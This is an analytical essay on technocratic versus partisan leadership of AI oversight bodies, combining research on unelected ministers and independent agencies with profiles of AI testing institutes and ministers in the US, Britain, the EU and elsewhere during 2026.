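# Technocratic Leadership of AI Oversight Bodies and Democratic Accountability

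## What a technocratic minister is and why governments appoint them

Most ministers in democracies are politicians who belong to a party and have won an election or hope to win one. Sometimes a head of government instead appoints someone from outside this group, such as a professor or a senior civil servant. Political scientists call a minister technocratic if they have never stood for or held elected office, have never belonged to a party, and have expertise relevant to their portfolio, the policy area their ministry covers.

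Governments now face the same choice with artificial intelligence. They are setting up AI oversight bodies, which are public bodies that test, regulate or investigate advanced AI rather than promote it or invest in it. A nonpartisan expert, an elected politician or someone from the AI industry could run them. These bodies are too new to have much of a track record, so most of the evidence on who does the job well comes from finance ministries, health departments and older regulators. A review of that evidence has to start with what an unelected minister changes in a parliamentary system.

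### The chain of delegation

Strøm (2000), in *Delegation and Accountability in Parliamentary Democracies*, describes parliamentary government as a chain of delegation. Voters delegate power to a parliament, parliament to a government, the head of government to ministers, and ministers to officials. At each link, the agent will know more about the job than whoever delegated it, and may want different things.

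Two problems follow, which economists call adverse selection and moral hazard. Adverse selection means picking the wrong agent because their abilities and aims are hard to see beforehand. Moral hazard means the agent neglects the job or pursues other aims once in the post, because nobody can watch everything. Strøm thinks parliamentary systems handle adverse selection fairly well and moral hazard less reliably. They rely on screening people before they reach office, and parties do most of it. A typical minister has spent years on committees, in campaigns and in junior posts, where colleagues could see whether they were competent and trustworthy.

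Nobody in the governing parties has watched a technocratic minister in that way. A party also cannot threaten to deny renomination to someone who never sought a nomination, and voters who dislike the minister's decisions can punish only the parties behind the appointment. But the prime minister can still dismiss the minister, and parliament can still bring down the government.

Technocratic ministers are probably defined more by having no party than by having no seat in parliament. Dutch ministers give up their seats when they take office but remain party politicians. Britain and Ireland expect ministers to sit in parliament, which rules out technocratic ministers in the strict sense. A British prime minister who wants an outside expert in the government usually gives that person a seat in the House of Lords.

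How much accountability remains under a technocratic minister depends on what the word means, and people use it for almost anything good about government. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines it more narrowly as a relationship between an official and a forum, such as a parliament, a court or an audit office. The official has a duty to explain and justify his or her conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the official may face consequences. Without possible consequences, the official would only be volunteering information. The consequences can be informal: Edith Cresson, a European commissioner who faced allegations of nepotism, lost her public standing through the publicity alone. Publishing documents does not meet this definition, because no particular forum has to read them. Consulting the public beforehand does not meet it either, because accountability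 concerns what an official has already done. A technocratic minister can meet every part of Bovens's definition, but does not face consequences imposed directly by voters.

### Ministers, agency heads and advisers

Mario Monti is a standard example of a technocrat. An economics professor and former European commissioner, he became Italy's prime minister in November 2011, during a debt crisis, and also served as finance minister for his first months in office.

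An outsider, like a technocrat, has no party, but lacks expertise in the portfolio and often owes the job to the head of government's trust. Vittori, Pilet and colleagues (2023), in *Technocratic Ministers in Office in European Countries (2000–2020)*, give the example of Letizia Moratti, who became Italy's education minister in 2001 with a degree in political science and a career as an oil industry executive.

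Expert politicians have both subject knowledge and party ties. Jacques Delors, France's finance minister in the early 1980s, had worked at the Bank of France and sat in the European Parliament as a Socialist. Alexiadou and Gunaydin's *Commitment or Expertise?* counts him as an expert although he had no formal training in economics, which suggests how loosely the word "expert" can be used.

Industry-drawn leaders come from the sector they oversee. Anders Borg, Sweden's finance minister from 2006 to 2014, had been an economist in the financial sector. Borg also fits more than one category. Alexiadou and Gunaydin class him as a technocrat because he had never held elected office, but he had also been a policy adviser to the Moderate Party, so a definition that excludes anyone with party ties would not include him. Movement in either direction between a regulator and its industry is called the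 revolving door. Critics fear that it leads to capture, in which a regulator's decisions favour the firms it regulates. Many governments respond with a cooling-off period, during which officials may not handle matters involving a past employer, or may not join a regulated firm after they leave.

All four examples are ministers, but most of the people who oversee AI are not. Vittori and colleagues count as a minister anyone with a permanent seat and a vote in the cabinet, so ministers share in decisions on everything from taxes to war. An agency head runs a body with a particular task set by law. Alexiadou and Gunaydin describe officials of independent agencies as people who should pursue one mandate regardless of its effect on the next election, while a finance minister must constantly trade off the interests of different groups. Agency heads often have removal protection, meaning the law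 allows their dismissal only for stated causes or by a stated procedure. Ministers generally have none, so a prime minister who appoints a technocrat to run the budget can remove them at any time. Advisers make no decisions and have influence only while someone with power listens to them. Findings about ministers therefore apply only indirectly to AI agency heads, and even less directly to advisers.

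### How common they are

The best count of technocratic ministers comes from Vittori and colleagues' Technocratic Ministers Dataset. It covers 7,035 ministerial appointments in 297 cabinets from 2000 to 2020, across 31 European countries (the 27 members of the European Union plus Iceland, Norway, Switzerland and the United Kingdom). Country experts used official websites and other sources to check whether each minister had ever joined a party or run for office at any level, successfully or not. Ministers who had done either counted as partisan. Technocrats who campaigned for re-election alongside the government no longer counted as technocrats from then on.

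The researchers compared the remaining ministers' education and careers with their portfolios. The test is generous, since either an economics degree or time working in a bank makes a finance minister an expert. Only a handful failed it, so either outsiders are very rare in European cabinets or the test is easy to pass. By the same standard, a computer science graduate who had never worked on machine learning would presumably count as an expert on AI.

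The result was 845 technocratic ministers, about 12% of the total. Their average share rose from 9.5% in the 2000s to 14.2% in the 2010s. The count depends heavily on the rule excluding people who had belonged to a party. Of the ministers, 1,295 had never stood for election, but several hundred of those had been party members.

The share of technocrats more than doubled in the Baltic states and in Southern Europe, grew by 59% in Western Europe and fell by about a quarter in Northern Europe. In Cyprus, Bulgaria and Hungary, technocrats made up more than a quarter of all ministers. They served across government, most often in justice (8.4% of technocratic appointments), health (8.2%) and finance (8%). Research and technology, the portfolio nearest to AI, accounted for 2% to 5% of technocratic posts in four of the five regions and none in the Baltic states.

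Whole governments of experts are much rarer than single expert ministers. In *Defining and classifying technocrat‐led and technocratic governments*, McDonnell and Valbruzzi (2014) found 24 governments under a technocratic prime minister in European Union democracies between the end of the Second World War and June 2013. Only six had both a majority of technocrats and the power to change policy rather than just run the government until an election.

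Senior civil servants were the largest group of technocrats in the dataset, at 32%, followed by academics at 19% and business executives at 15%. Another 9% came from the law and 5.5% from diplomacy. About 37% held a doctorate. Law and economics were the most common subjects, at 26% each, compared with 17% for science, technology, engineering and mathematics. The typical European technocrat is a jurist or economist who already worked for the state, rather than an engineer. Only the 15% from business could have been drawn from industry, and that figure does not show how many went on to oversee their old sector.

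Ministers without a party are even more common in autocracies, where they hold about 30% of cabinet posts, according to an analysis that draws on the Nuffield Politics Research Centre's *WhoGov*, a dataset of cabinet members in 177 countries since 1966. That share includes loyalists with no special knowledge, so it is not directly comparable with the European figure of 14.2%. But it suggests that ministers without parties are not unique to modern, complicated democracies.

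### Why governments appoint them

Alexiadou and Gunaydin think governments appoint technocratic finance ministers mainly because their careers leave them freer to pursue unpopular policies, and less because they understand technical subjects. They argue that what a minister achieves depends on ability, which combines technical knowledge with political experience, and on effort, which depends on what the minister's career rewards. A politician who cuts pensions loses votes, while a professor who does so goes back to a university or a bank, where colleagues may well approve. In a crisis, then, a prime minister can choose an experienced politician who could get the cuts through the party but might delay them, or a technocrat who will push hard but has never had to win over a backbencher. George Papaconstantinou, Greece's finance minister early in its debt crisis, later wrote that the crisis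 was "erasing political careers".

They tested this by estimating the odds that a finance minister was of a given type in each of 13 Western European democracies, for each year from 1980 to 2014. After the 2008 financial crisis, the odds of a technocrat were about eight times higher, and the odds of a party heavyweight about six times higher. The odds of an expert of any kind, elected or not, did not rise detectably, though they should have if prime ministers had been choosing ministers for their knowledge.

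As a second test, Alexiadou and Gunaydin compared open-list and closed-list voting systems. Under open lists, candidates of the same party compete for personal votes, so a minister who signs an unpopular budget loses votes personally. Under closed lists, the party decides who gets a seat, so ministers benefit from being loyal to it. During the crisis years, prime ministers tended to appoint technocrats in open-list systems and senior politicians in closed-list systems. Alexiadou and Gunaydin also checked whether technocrats were compromise candidates between coalition partners who disagreed. This seems unlikely, because the odds of a technocrat being appointed were nearly three times higher when the prime minister's own party controlled the finance ministry.

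The pattern is persuasive, though the numbers are rough. The standard error on the eightfold figure allows for anything from one and a half times to about forty. The inference about motives is also indirect, because nobody asked the prime ministers about theirs. The study suggests that governments could find expertise among their own politicians and went outside for someone willing to take the blame. It does not show that expertise is worthless, since every technocrat in it was an expert by definition.

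AI may differ from finance in this respect. Parliaments contain plenty of economists but probably very few people who could assess a frontier model, so a shortage of knowledge is a more plausible reason to appoint a technocrat for AI. The commitment argument is also somewhat weaker, since strict AI rules would first burden a few companies rather than millions of pensioners.

Finance ministers appointed in a slump are a special case. Earlier studies of caretaker and fully technocratic cabinets, which tend to follow a breakdown, linked them to recessions and political scandals. *Exploring the Causes of Technocratic Minister Appointments in Europe* (Pilet, Puleo and Vittori, 2023) excluded those cabinets and examined every portfolio in ordinary party governments in 30 countries from 2000 to 2022. It found no significant effect of growth or unemployment on the appointment of technocrats. Perceived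 corruption was associated with slightly more technocrats, but the association disappeared once the study controlled for the other factors.

They also looked at electoral volatility, the amount by which votes shift between parties from one election to the next. Earlier work on Western Europe had found that governments appoint more technocrats when volatility is high, perhaps to spread the responsibility. Pilet and colleagues could not reproduce this. They suggest that their shorter period and their inclusion of Eastern Europe, where votes routinely swing widely, may explain the difference, so the question is open.

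Cabinets had more technocrats when populist parties held a larger share of the governing side's seats. With everything else in the model held constant, a government made up entirely of populists was associated with a technocratic share 27 percentage points higher than a government with none. This seems odd, given how populists talk about experts. Populists and technocrats may share a belief in a common good that parties only obstruct. Populist parties, which are often new to power, may also be short of qualified people, or they may want to reassure markets and allies. Pilet and colleagues say they cannot tell from their data which explanation is right. Their model did include a measure of how many governing parties were new to office, and it made no difference, which counts a little against the shortage of qualified people as an explanation.

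Presidents also influenced the appointment of nonpartisan ministers, at least in the 1990s. Amorim Neto and Strøm (2006), in *Breaking the Parliamentary Chain of Delegation*, studied 134 European cabinets from that decade. Half of the countries had an elected president alongside a prime minister. They modelled appointments as a bargain in which the prime minister proposes ministers and the president can refuse them. Nonpartisan ministers were more common where the president had more power and where the prime minister's electoral prospects were worse. A minister without a party may therefore be the president's choice or a compromise acceptable to both.

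### Why simple comparisons mislead

It is hard to say whether technocrats do a better job than party ministers, because governments do not appoint them at random. If growth is lower under technocratic finance ministers than under party ones, the cause may be the collapse in growth that led to many of their appointments. The comparison can also make technocrats look better than they are, since economies that have hit bottom tend to recover under anybody. And if a prime minister has already decided on painful reform and picks a technocrat to carry it out, the prime minister deserves some of the credit.

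Geography also makes it hard to compare technocrats with party ministers. A plain European average would largely compare Bulgarian and Cypriot cabinets with Danish ones, and the populist parties that bring in technocrats have policies of their own. Technocrats appear to leave office sooner than party ministers, but Vittori and colleagues found that the gap comes mostly from short-lived crisis cabinets. Comparisons of AI bodies will have the same problem, because a government that hires a leading scientist to run its testing institute probably also gives the institute money and legal powers, and the scientist will get the credit for their effects.

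A common partial remedy is difference-in-differences. If one ministry passes from a politician to a technocrat while others stay with politicians, this method takes the change in the first ministry's results and subtracts the change in the others' results over the same period. The estimate is reliable only if the results of all the ministries would have moved in parallel without the switch.

That condition is hard to meet, because a crisis that brings in a technocrat is also likely to affect the ministry's results. The most useful cases are those where a post changes hands for reasons unrelated to the ministry's performance, such as a coalition partner leaving over another issue.

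## Who runs AI oversight bodies at the end of 2026

People in AI posts now include most of the types of leader that political scientists distinguish among ministers. An engineering professor is the acting head of the US government's AI testing centre. Britain's AI minister is an elected politician who used to be a venture capitalist, and the chairman of Siemens advises the European Commission on industrial AI. But these people's jobs differ a great deal, and not all of them involve overseeing AI.

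The American centre and Britain's AI Security Institute oversee AI only in a limited sense. They test advanced models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks, but cannot order a company to change or withhold a model. The European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission, has legal powers over the makers of general-purpose models. People in other posts promote AI by building computing capacity or encouraging firms to use it, or they advise someone who does.

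The table lists eight of the main posts, based on the latest public announcements. The heads of the two testing bodies come first, then ministers, White House officials and an adviser.

| Post | Holder | Previous career | Elected? | Who appoints | Who can dismiss | In post since |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acting director, US testing centre (CAISSI) | Arvind Raman | Engineering dean at Purdue University | No | Commerce Department | Commerce secretary or president | July 2026 |
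| Interim director, UK AI Security Institute | Adam Beaumont | Chief AI officer at GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency | No | UK government | UK government | September 2025 |
| Minister for AI, UK | Kanishka Narayan | Venture capitalist | Yes, in 2024 | Prime minister | Prime minister | July 2026 |
| Minister of AI and Digital Innovation, Canada | Evan Solomon | Broadcaster and journalist | Yes, in 2025 | Prime minister | Prime minister | May 2025 |
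| Head of the Super Intelligence Force, US | Jay Clayton | Corporate lawyer, financial regulator, prosecutor | No | President | President | October 2026 |
| Director, White House science office | Michael Kratsios | Investment and AI company executive | No | President, with the Senate's consent | President | March 2025 |
| National cyber director, US | Kirsten Davies | Corporate security chief, then Pentagon technology chief | No | President, with the Senate's consent | President | November 2026 |
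| Adviser on industrial AI, EU | Jim Hagemann Snabe | Chairman of Siemens, former head of SAP | No | European Commission | European Commission | June 2026 |

Only two of the eight people in the table have won an election, and both are ministers. Officials do the testing, and most of the eight hold their jobs for as long as a president or prime minister wants them to.

### The US testing centre

The Commerce Department set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, on President Biden's instructions. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said at the time that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal measurement laboratory.

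In April 2026 the department chose Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, to run the centre, but he was out within days. According to the department's account in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026), Burns was still going through onboarding when officials picked someone else. The department said it had decided to move in a different direction. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, summarised a Washington Post report that the White House removed Burns after realising he had worked for Anthropic. Anthropic had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models, and Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, had declared the company a supply chain risk.

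The two accounts are compatible, since the department never said why it changed its mind. It seems unlikely that nobody had noticed Burns's most recent employer, so the Post's sources may have simplified the story. The government seems to have treated Burns's old firm as a reason against the appointment, whereas the usual worry is that leaders from industry will go easy on their former employers.

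The replacement was Chris Fall, a science administrator. According to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026), Fall had worked at the Office of Naval Research, the White House science office and the Department of Energy, where he ran the Office of Science in the first Trump administration. He then spent three years as a vice president at MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the government. Fall had never worked for an AI developer and had spent most of his career in government, so he resembles European technocrats, who also tend to come from the state.

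Fall's expertise gave him little influence. In the summer of 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable, two powerful Anthropic models. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported that Fall was briefed on what the models could do, and that his staff appear to have tested one of them days before it went offline. But the decision came out of a contest between people who had influence with the president, including the White House chief of staff, the treasury secretary, several business leaders and David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser. The centre had some of the strongest technical staff in Washington, among them the former OpenAI researcher Paul Christiano, but no one in government or at the companies was legally required to listen to them.

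By then, the administration had started to give the centre's work to other agencies. On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an executive order on AI and security. It told the treasury secretary and the heads of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to build a classified process for measuring how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The NSA's director decides when to share the results with developers and researchers. The order also invited companies to give the government access to new models up to 30 days before release, compared with a reported 90 days in an earlier draft.

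A week later the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told the centre to stop publishing reports on models while the administration put the order into effect. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarised the story, one of those officials was Sean Cairncross, then the national cyber director. Officials worried that people could misuse models like Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. That is a reasonable ground for withholding details that could help an attacker, such as how a model breaks into networks, but a weaker one for withholding every report. The centre had published such reports before and could have left out the sensitive parts.

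Members of both parties objected. In a letter released on 26 June, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked Cairncross and Kratsios to let the centre publish as far as possible (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He accepted that the NSA had expertise the centre lacked, but argued that open findings help other researchers and help American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. He wanted the two agencies to work together.

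The halt had exceptions. On 23 July the centre and its British counterpart published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. CAISI (2026) found that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a corporate network, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. The centre also posted an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that came out a week after the reported order to stop. It still issues guidance too, and NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on a draft about measuring how much AI adds to what people can do. Press reports that the centre has stopped publishing its research therefore slightly overstate the halt. Both assessments were of Chinese models, though, and those are the easiest reports for an American administration to release.

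Fall resigned on 20 July, after three months. A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary (*Scoop*, 2026). That seems inconsistent with the department's April announcement, which called Fall the centre's "next Director" and praised his scientific leadership. After the resignation, the department said it expected to name a successor within weeks. In the meantime Raman, who had become director of NIST only on 30 June, took over as acting head of the centre as well. Stanciuc (2026), in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*, noted that this left the centre without permanent leadership while Washington was rethinking its policy on advanced models.

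On 13 August Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, wrote to Lutnick to ask why the White House had ousted both directors, as the press had reported, and why it had stopped the centre from publishing (Khanna 2026). He also asked why the centre had taken down documents about its testing agreements with companies. In May the department had removed a web page on agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft without explanation. Khanna also asked about Kimi K3's security, how the department would assess Chinese models without a permanent director, and whether the centre would keep testing those models for propaganda. He complained that recent evaluations of Chinese models had dropped the propaganda tests, although the administration's own AI plan had called for them. The deadline for answers was 1 September.

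In early November the centre still had no permanent head, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. By then it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists its duties, which include evaluating risks from cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, but also guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. Its parent institute exists to promote innovation and industrial competitiveness, according to the Department of Commerce's *National Institute of Standards and Technology*. Part of the main American oversight body's role is therefore to promote the industry it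 tests.

The American centre is also small. ABC News put its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's. Transformer also counted a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years, which brings the centre's budget to about $15 million this year. By that count the British institute has almost six times as much money, and it has more than three times the staff. Both comparisons put the British budget between $80 million and $90 million. When OpenAI and Anthropic released safety documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable, they listed several vulnerabilities found by British testers and none found by the American centre. The gap in resources may explain this difference, though the centre may have reported its findings privately.

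### Who the centre reports to

The centre's director formally answers to the director of NIST, who answers to the commerce secretary, who answers to the president. Raman now holds the first two of these posts, so nobody inside NIST supervises the centre's acting director.

In practice, the centre seems to report to the White House. In October Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information, a technology news site, that three senior officials from the centre would move to the White House and report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A senior Commerce official said Lutnick had invited the two men six months earlier to help manage the centre, which would have been around the time Burns lost the job. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In November ABC News cited two former government officials,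 who asked not to be identified, as saying the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Both stories describe the centre moving closer to the White House, but both rest on unnamed sources, and the White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre.

Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or bury findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy group, said the hope was for "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" to make policy in the public's interest. Others thought that being closer to Trump could bring the centre attention and perhaps money. They have a point, because powerful people ignored the centre under Fall. A White House official who relies on its tests could give them some influence, but could also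 choose which ones to withhold from everyone else, and Cairncross had already helped to stop the reports.

The informality also creates a problem for accountability, which, as Bovens defines it, needs an identifiable official who must explain a decision to a forum that can question it. When Budd wanted the reports published, he wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios at the White House. Seven weeks later, Khanna wrote to Lutnick at the Commerce Department about the same small centre. It is not obvious which of the recipients could have answered for the centre.

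The reporting line then changed again. On 20 November, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Pentagon CIO replaces White House cyber director Sean Cairncross in major shakeup* that Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, was taking over as White House cyber director. If the centre's officials did move to the White House, one of their two bosses left within about six weeks. Cairncross had been a senior official of the Republican National Committee, whereas Davies made her career in corporate cybersecurity and knows much more about the technical side. CISA, one of the three agencies in charge of the classified tests, also had no permanent head. Trump has nominated Michael LoSapio, the security chief at the data analysis company Palantir, to run it.

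Jay Clayton ranks above all of these people, at least in name. On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Clayton, who had recently become director of national intelligence. The announcement came days after Trump met the leaders of the largest AI companies, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the force will consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies. Reuters described Clayton's task as coordinating government efforts to keep the United States ahead in the technology. That makes the force mainly a body for coordination and promotion, although the White House mentioned it when the Associated Press asked about the testing centre.

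Clayton was a corporate lawyer, then chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, and later the chief federal prosecutor in Manhattan. None of this is expertise in AI, so by the strict definition he is an outsider rather than a technocrat. It could be counted in his favour that he has run a regulator overseeing a rich and complicated industry, which none of the centre's recent heads had done. The Senate examined him in July for the intelligence job, but he did not need its approval to lead on AI, which he does alongside a full-time post.

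### Britain

When Andy Burnham became Britain's prime minister in July 2026, he abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and merged its work into a new business department under Jonathan Reynolds. This ended the post of technology secretary, and its holder, Liz Kendall, lost her job. Dharampal-Hornby and Pratty (2026), in *Kanishka Narayan named UK's first cabinet-level AI minister*, reported that Narayan, who had been Kendall's junior minister, would sit in the cabinet with a brief confined to AI. Critics had said that his earlier job, which included online safety, was too broad.

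Narayan is an elected politician who also comes, more or less, from industry. Venture capitalists invest in technology companies, though not necessarily in AI developers. He entered parliament in July 2024, became a minister 14 months later and reached the cabinet within about two years. His party has had less time to screen him in the way Strøm describes than it would with most ministers, but more than any party has had with Clayton or Raman.

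Much of the public welcome for Narayan's promotion came from business. Matt Clifford, a former government adviser on AI, praised Narayan's energy. In ITPro's *AI minister secures cabinet seat as DSIT merged with new business department*, the head of the cloud company Civo hoped that a cabinet minister could speed up national AI infrastructure and give British firms "proactive backing". Narayan called AI's best case "compelling beyond our dreams" and said its risks, including to jobs, were also real. The industry's approval suggests that it sees the post mainly as a source of support, though this does not mean the industry has captured the minister.

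Narayan's official profile, *The Rt Hon Kanishka Narayan MP*, lists his duties under two departments. At the business department he handles growth zones, semiconductors, robotics, British-owned AI capacity and the adoption of AI across the economy. At the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the government's work, he handles AI strategy, the use of AI in public services and the AI Security Institute. This separates oversight from most of the promotion more clearly than the American arrangement does. But the same minister is responsible for both, and he would have to settle any conflict if tests raised concerns about a company Britain hoped to attract.

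The institute itself has specialist leaders. In 2023 the government set up the taskforce that became the institute, with Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, as chair. Beaumont, who had been GCHQ's chief AI officer, became interim director in September 2025. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, used to work at OpenAI and was also the AI adviser to Burnham's predecessor. According to Transformer, links like these help to explain why the institute has more influence in government than the American centre, although neither has regulatory powers. The institute gives its findings to regulators and works with the National Cyber Security Centre.

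Both countries' testing bodies had temporary heads throughout the summer of 2026. The British one still kept finding flaws in frontier models, with a much larger budget and ministers who listened to it. The American centre's lack of a permanent director therefore looks more like another sign of how little the administration values it than the root of its weakness.

### The European Union

The EU comes closest to putting an AI regulator under a nonpartisan official. When the Commission opened its AI Office in 2024, it appointed as director Lucilla Sioli, an economist who had worked at the Commission since 1997. She had not run for office in that time or come from a technology company. The office's tasks also include encouraging the use of AI in Europe.

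The Commission's most disputed AI appointment was that of an adviser, Siemens chairman Snabe. In June 2026 it asked him to advise its president, Ursula von der Leyen, and its technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, on how European industry could use more AI. He serves unpaid until the end of March 2027 and is to write a report on topics such as AI infrastructure and frontier technologies.

Siemens had just spent months lobbying to have AI in industrial machinery largely exempted from the EU's AI Act, with support from the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz. A European Parliament committee agreed to the exemption in May. In *Von der Leyen's AI pick triggers conflict-of-interest criticism* (Politico Europe, 2026), Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member who had worked on the law, said that Siemens had fought the rules and now got to decide how Europe would integrate AI. Brando Benifei, the Parliament's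 lead negotiator on AI, considered the lobbying legitimate but called the appointment "the wrong political signal".

The Commission said it had assessed the appointment and found no conflict between Snabe's advisory work and his other roles. He would step back from positions at Google Cloud's European arm and C3 AI, an American software company. The Commission did not mention Siemens, and it did not tell Politico Europe whether Snabe's meetings as adviser would count as contacts with Siemens in the EU's lobbying register, or how it would keep the company's influence out of the report. A spokesman said there were "specific safeguards" but declined to describe them, citing data protection.

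The critics overstate Snabe's power, because an adviser cannot decide anything and Siemens had won its exemption in committee before the appointment. But the Commission's defence is still weak. It asked Snabe to step back from two companies, which suggests it saw a potential conflict there, and the same reasoning applies more strongly to Siemens, which he chairs. Serving without pay does not help the defence either, since all his income comes from elsewhere.

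Earlier advisers and officials had withdrawn under similar pressure. Fiona Scott Morton, an American economist, withdrew in 2023 from the post of chief competition economist after criticism of her past consulting for Microsoft and Apple. President Macron of France also objected that she was not European. In 2024 Markus Pieper, a German member of the Parliament, resigned hours before starting as the Commission's envoy for small businesses, after colleagues questioned how the Commission had chosen him.

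### Canada, Germany and South Korea

Canada created its cabinet post for AI in May 2025. Prime Minister Mark Carney gave it to Evan Solomon, a longtime presenter of political programmes on television and radio who had won a seat in parliament a few weeks earlier. Solomon is the clearest example here of an elected politician without a technical or industry background, although, like a technocrat, he had almost no parliamentary experience when appointed.

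Germany took the opposite approach in the same month, when Merz chose Karsten Wildberger as its first minister for digital affairs and state modernisation. Wildberger had never held elected office and came straight from running Ceconomy, the company behind the MediaMarkt and Saturn electronics shops. His job was largely to modernise public administration, so it involved little regulation of his former industry.

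South Korea went furthest in hiring from AI companies. In the summer of 2025 President Lee Jae-myung made Bae Kyung-hoon, the head of LG's AI research arm, minister of science and technology. Ha Jung-woo, who had led AI research at the internet company Naver, became the president's senior secretary for AI. The ministry promotes the industry and administers the country's main AI law, so Bae took charge of rules that apply to his former employer. That August the ministry picked five teams to build national AI models with state support, and LG and Naver led two of them. In January 2026, after the first round of evaluation, it dropped Naver's team and kept LG's.

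## The case for nonpartisan experts

A president or prime minister can dismiss at will most of the people who now run AI oversight bodies. Supporters of nonpartisan experts think this makes the bodies hard to trust. One of their main arguments is that people have little reason to believe an elected government's promise to test AI models strictly for the next twenty years. This argument is more about whether promises are credible than about what experts know.

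### Promises that outlast an election

Majone (1998), a scholar of regulation, asked in *The Regulatory State and its Legitimacy Problems* why European governments had started to hand power to independent agencies, which they had rarely done before. He doubted that the traditional explanation, politicians' lack of expertise, was enough, because politicians write detailed tax laws and can hire consultants. Agencies also save legislators time and let them avoid blame, but neither advantage was new.

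He thought the main reason was "the need to achieve credible policy commitments". Democratic governments hold power for a few years, so they gain little from a policy whose benefits come after the next election. They also cannot stop their successors from reversing it, and anyone who has to plan around the policy knows this.

A power station, for example, is expensive and cannot be moved, so once a company has built one, the government can win votes by holding electricity prices below cost. Companies foresee this and build too little. A regulator who gains nothing from cheap electricity at election time can more believably promise not to do this. American cities regulated their own utilities in the nineteenth century, but nearly thirty states set up commissions to do it between 1907 and 1922. Some economic historians think the purpose was to stop cities from scaring off investors.

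Mukunda (2026), in *AI has no future without credible regulation*, applies similar reasoning to AI. He argues that the industry can plan around rules it dislikes, but not around rules that change every four years or at a president's whim. The rules also have to withstand pressure from the industry. A government that has promised to block dangerous models may find it hard to block one that belongs to a national champion when an election is near. An agency head who doesn't have to run for election has one less reason to give way.

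Majone thought that when an agency's decision has large effects outside its own field, elected politicians should settle the conflict, openly and by a known procedure. He thought overruling the agency should be neither too easy nor too hard. In Germany, the economics minister could approve a merger that the Cartel Office had refused, but had to ask another independent body for its opinion first, so ministers rarely overruled the office.

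### Taking decisions out of politics

The economist Alan Blinder served on President Clinton's Council of Economic Advisers before becoming vice chairman of the Federal Reserve. In *Is Government Too Political?* (1997), he compared the two. At the White House, a discussion might begin with which option was best for the public, but it soon turned to which interest groups would object. At the Federal Reserve, people argued about economic, social and legal merits, and partisan talk was "not just inappropriate, but ill-mannered". Blinder did not think the central bankers were cleverer or more honest, and attributed the difference to the conditions they worked under.

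The usual defence of independent central banks is that monetary policy is technical, takes a long time to work, and hurts before it helps, so politicians facing an election would tolerate too much inflation. Blinder accepted this argument but noticed that it applied about as well to taxes, health and the environment. "Perhaps the model should be extended to other arenas," he wrote.

He thought experts should make decisions that are mainly technical or whose good results take years to appear. He found decisions that help or hurt particular groups harder to assign. Lobbying does the most damage there, which is a reason to use experts, but choosing winners and losers is a value judgement, which favors leaving it to politicians. He called this "a genuine dilemma".

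Blinder's main example was an independent tax authority. Congress would decide what to tax and how much to redistribute, and the authority would work out the details. Congress could then vote on the whole package but not amend it. Congress had already done something similar with military bases. When members could not agree on which ones to close, a nonpartisan commission drew up a list, and Congress voted on all of it at once. The base closures are probably Blinder's best evidence that experts can get around party bargaining, though the process worked because Congress wanted to be rid of the decision.

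He also listed conditions that would keep such bodies democratic. Congress would set their goals and could take the power back, and politicians would appoint their leaders, who would have to explain their decisions. He admitted that scientific evidence rarely settles a policy question and that experts have political views too.

AI safety rules meet Blinder's first two tests fairly well, since they involve difficult technical judgements and impose costs now to prevent harm later. They run into his dilemma on the third, because they protect almost everyone but cost a few companies a lot. Nearly three decades later, Blinder's *Worlds Apart* (2026) illustrated how politicians treat such cases with a tax break that gives ten people a million dollars each and costs 20 million people a dollar each. The tax break is bad policy because it costs twice what it gives, but only the ten winners will notice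 it, and they will be grateful. A lax AI rule could similarly please a few companies while most of the people it puts at risk don't notice it.

His remedies had become more modest by then. He advised presidents to pass sound policies in their first 12 to 18 months, and told economists to care more about fairness and about the people who lose out while an economy adjusts. He did not repeat his call for more independent agencies.

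### Ability, effort and reputation

The economists Alesina and Tabellini, in *Bureaucrats or Politicians?*, published in 2007, worked out more exactly when each kind of leader should hold a task. In their model, the result of a policy is

y = θ + a + ε

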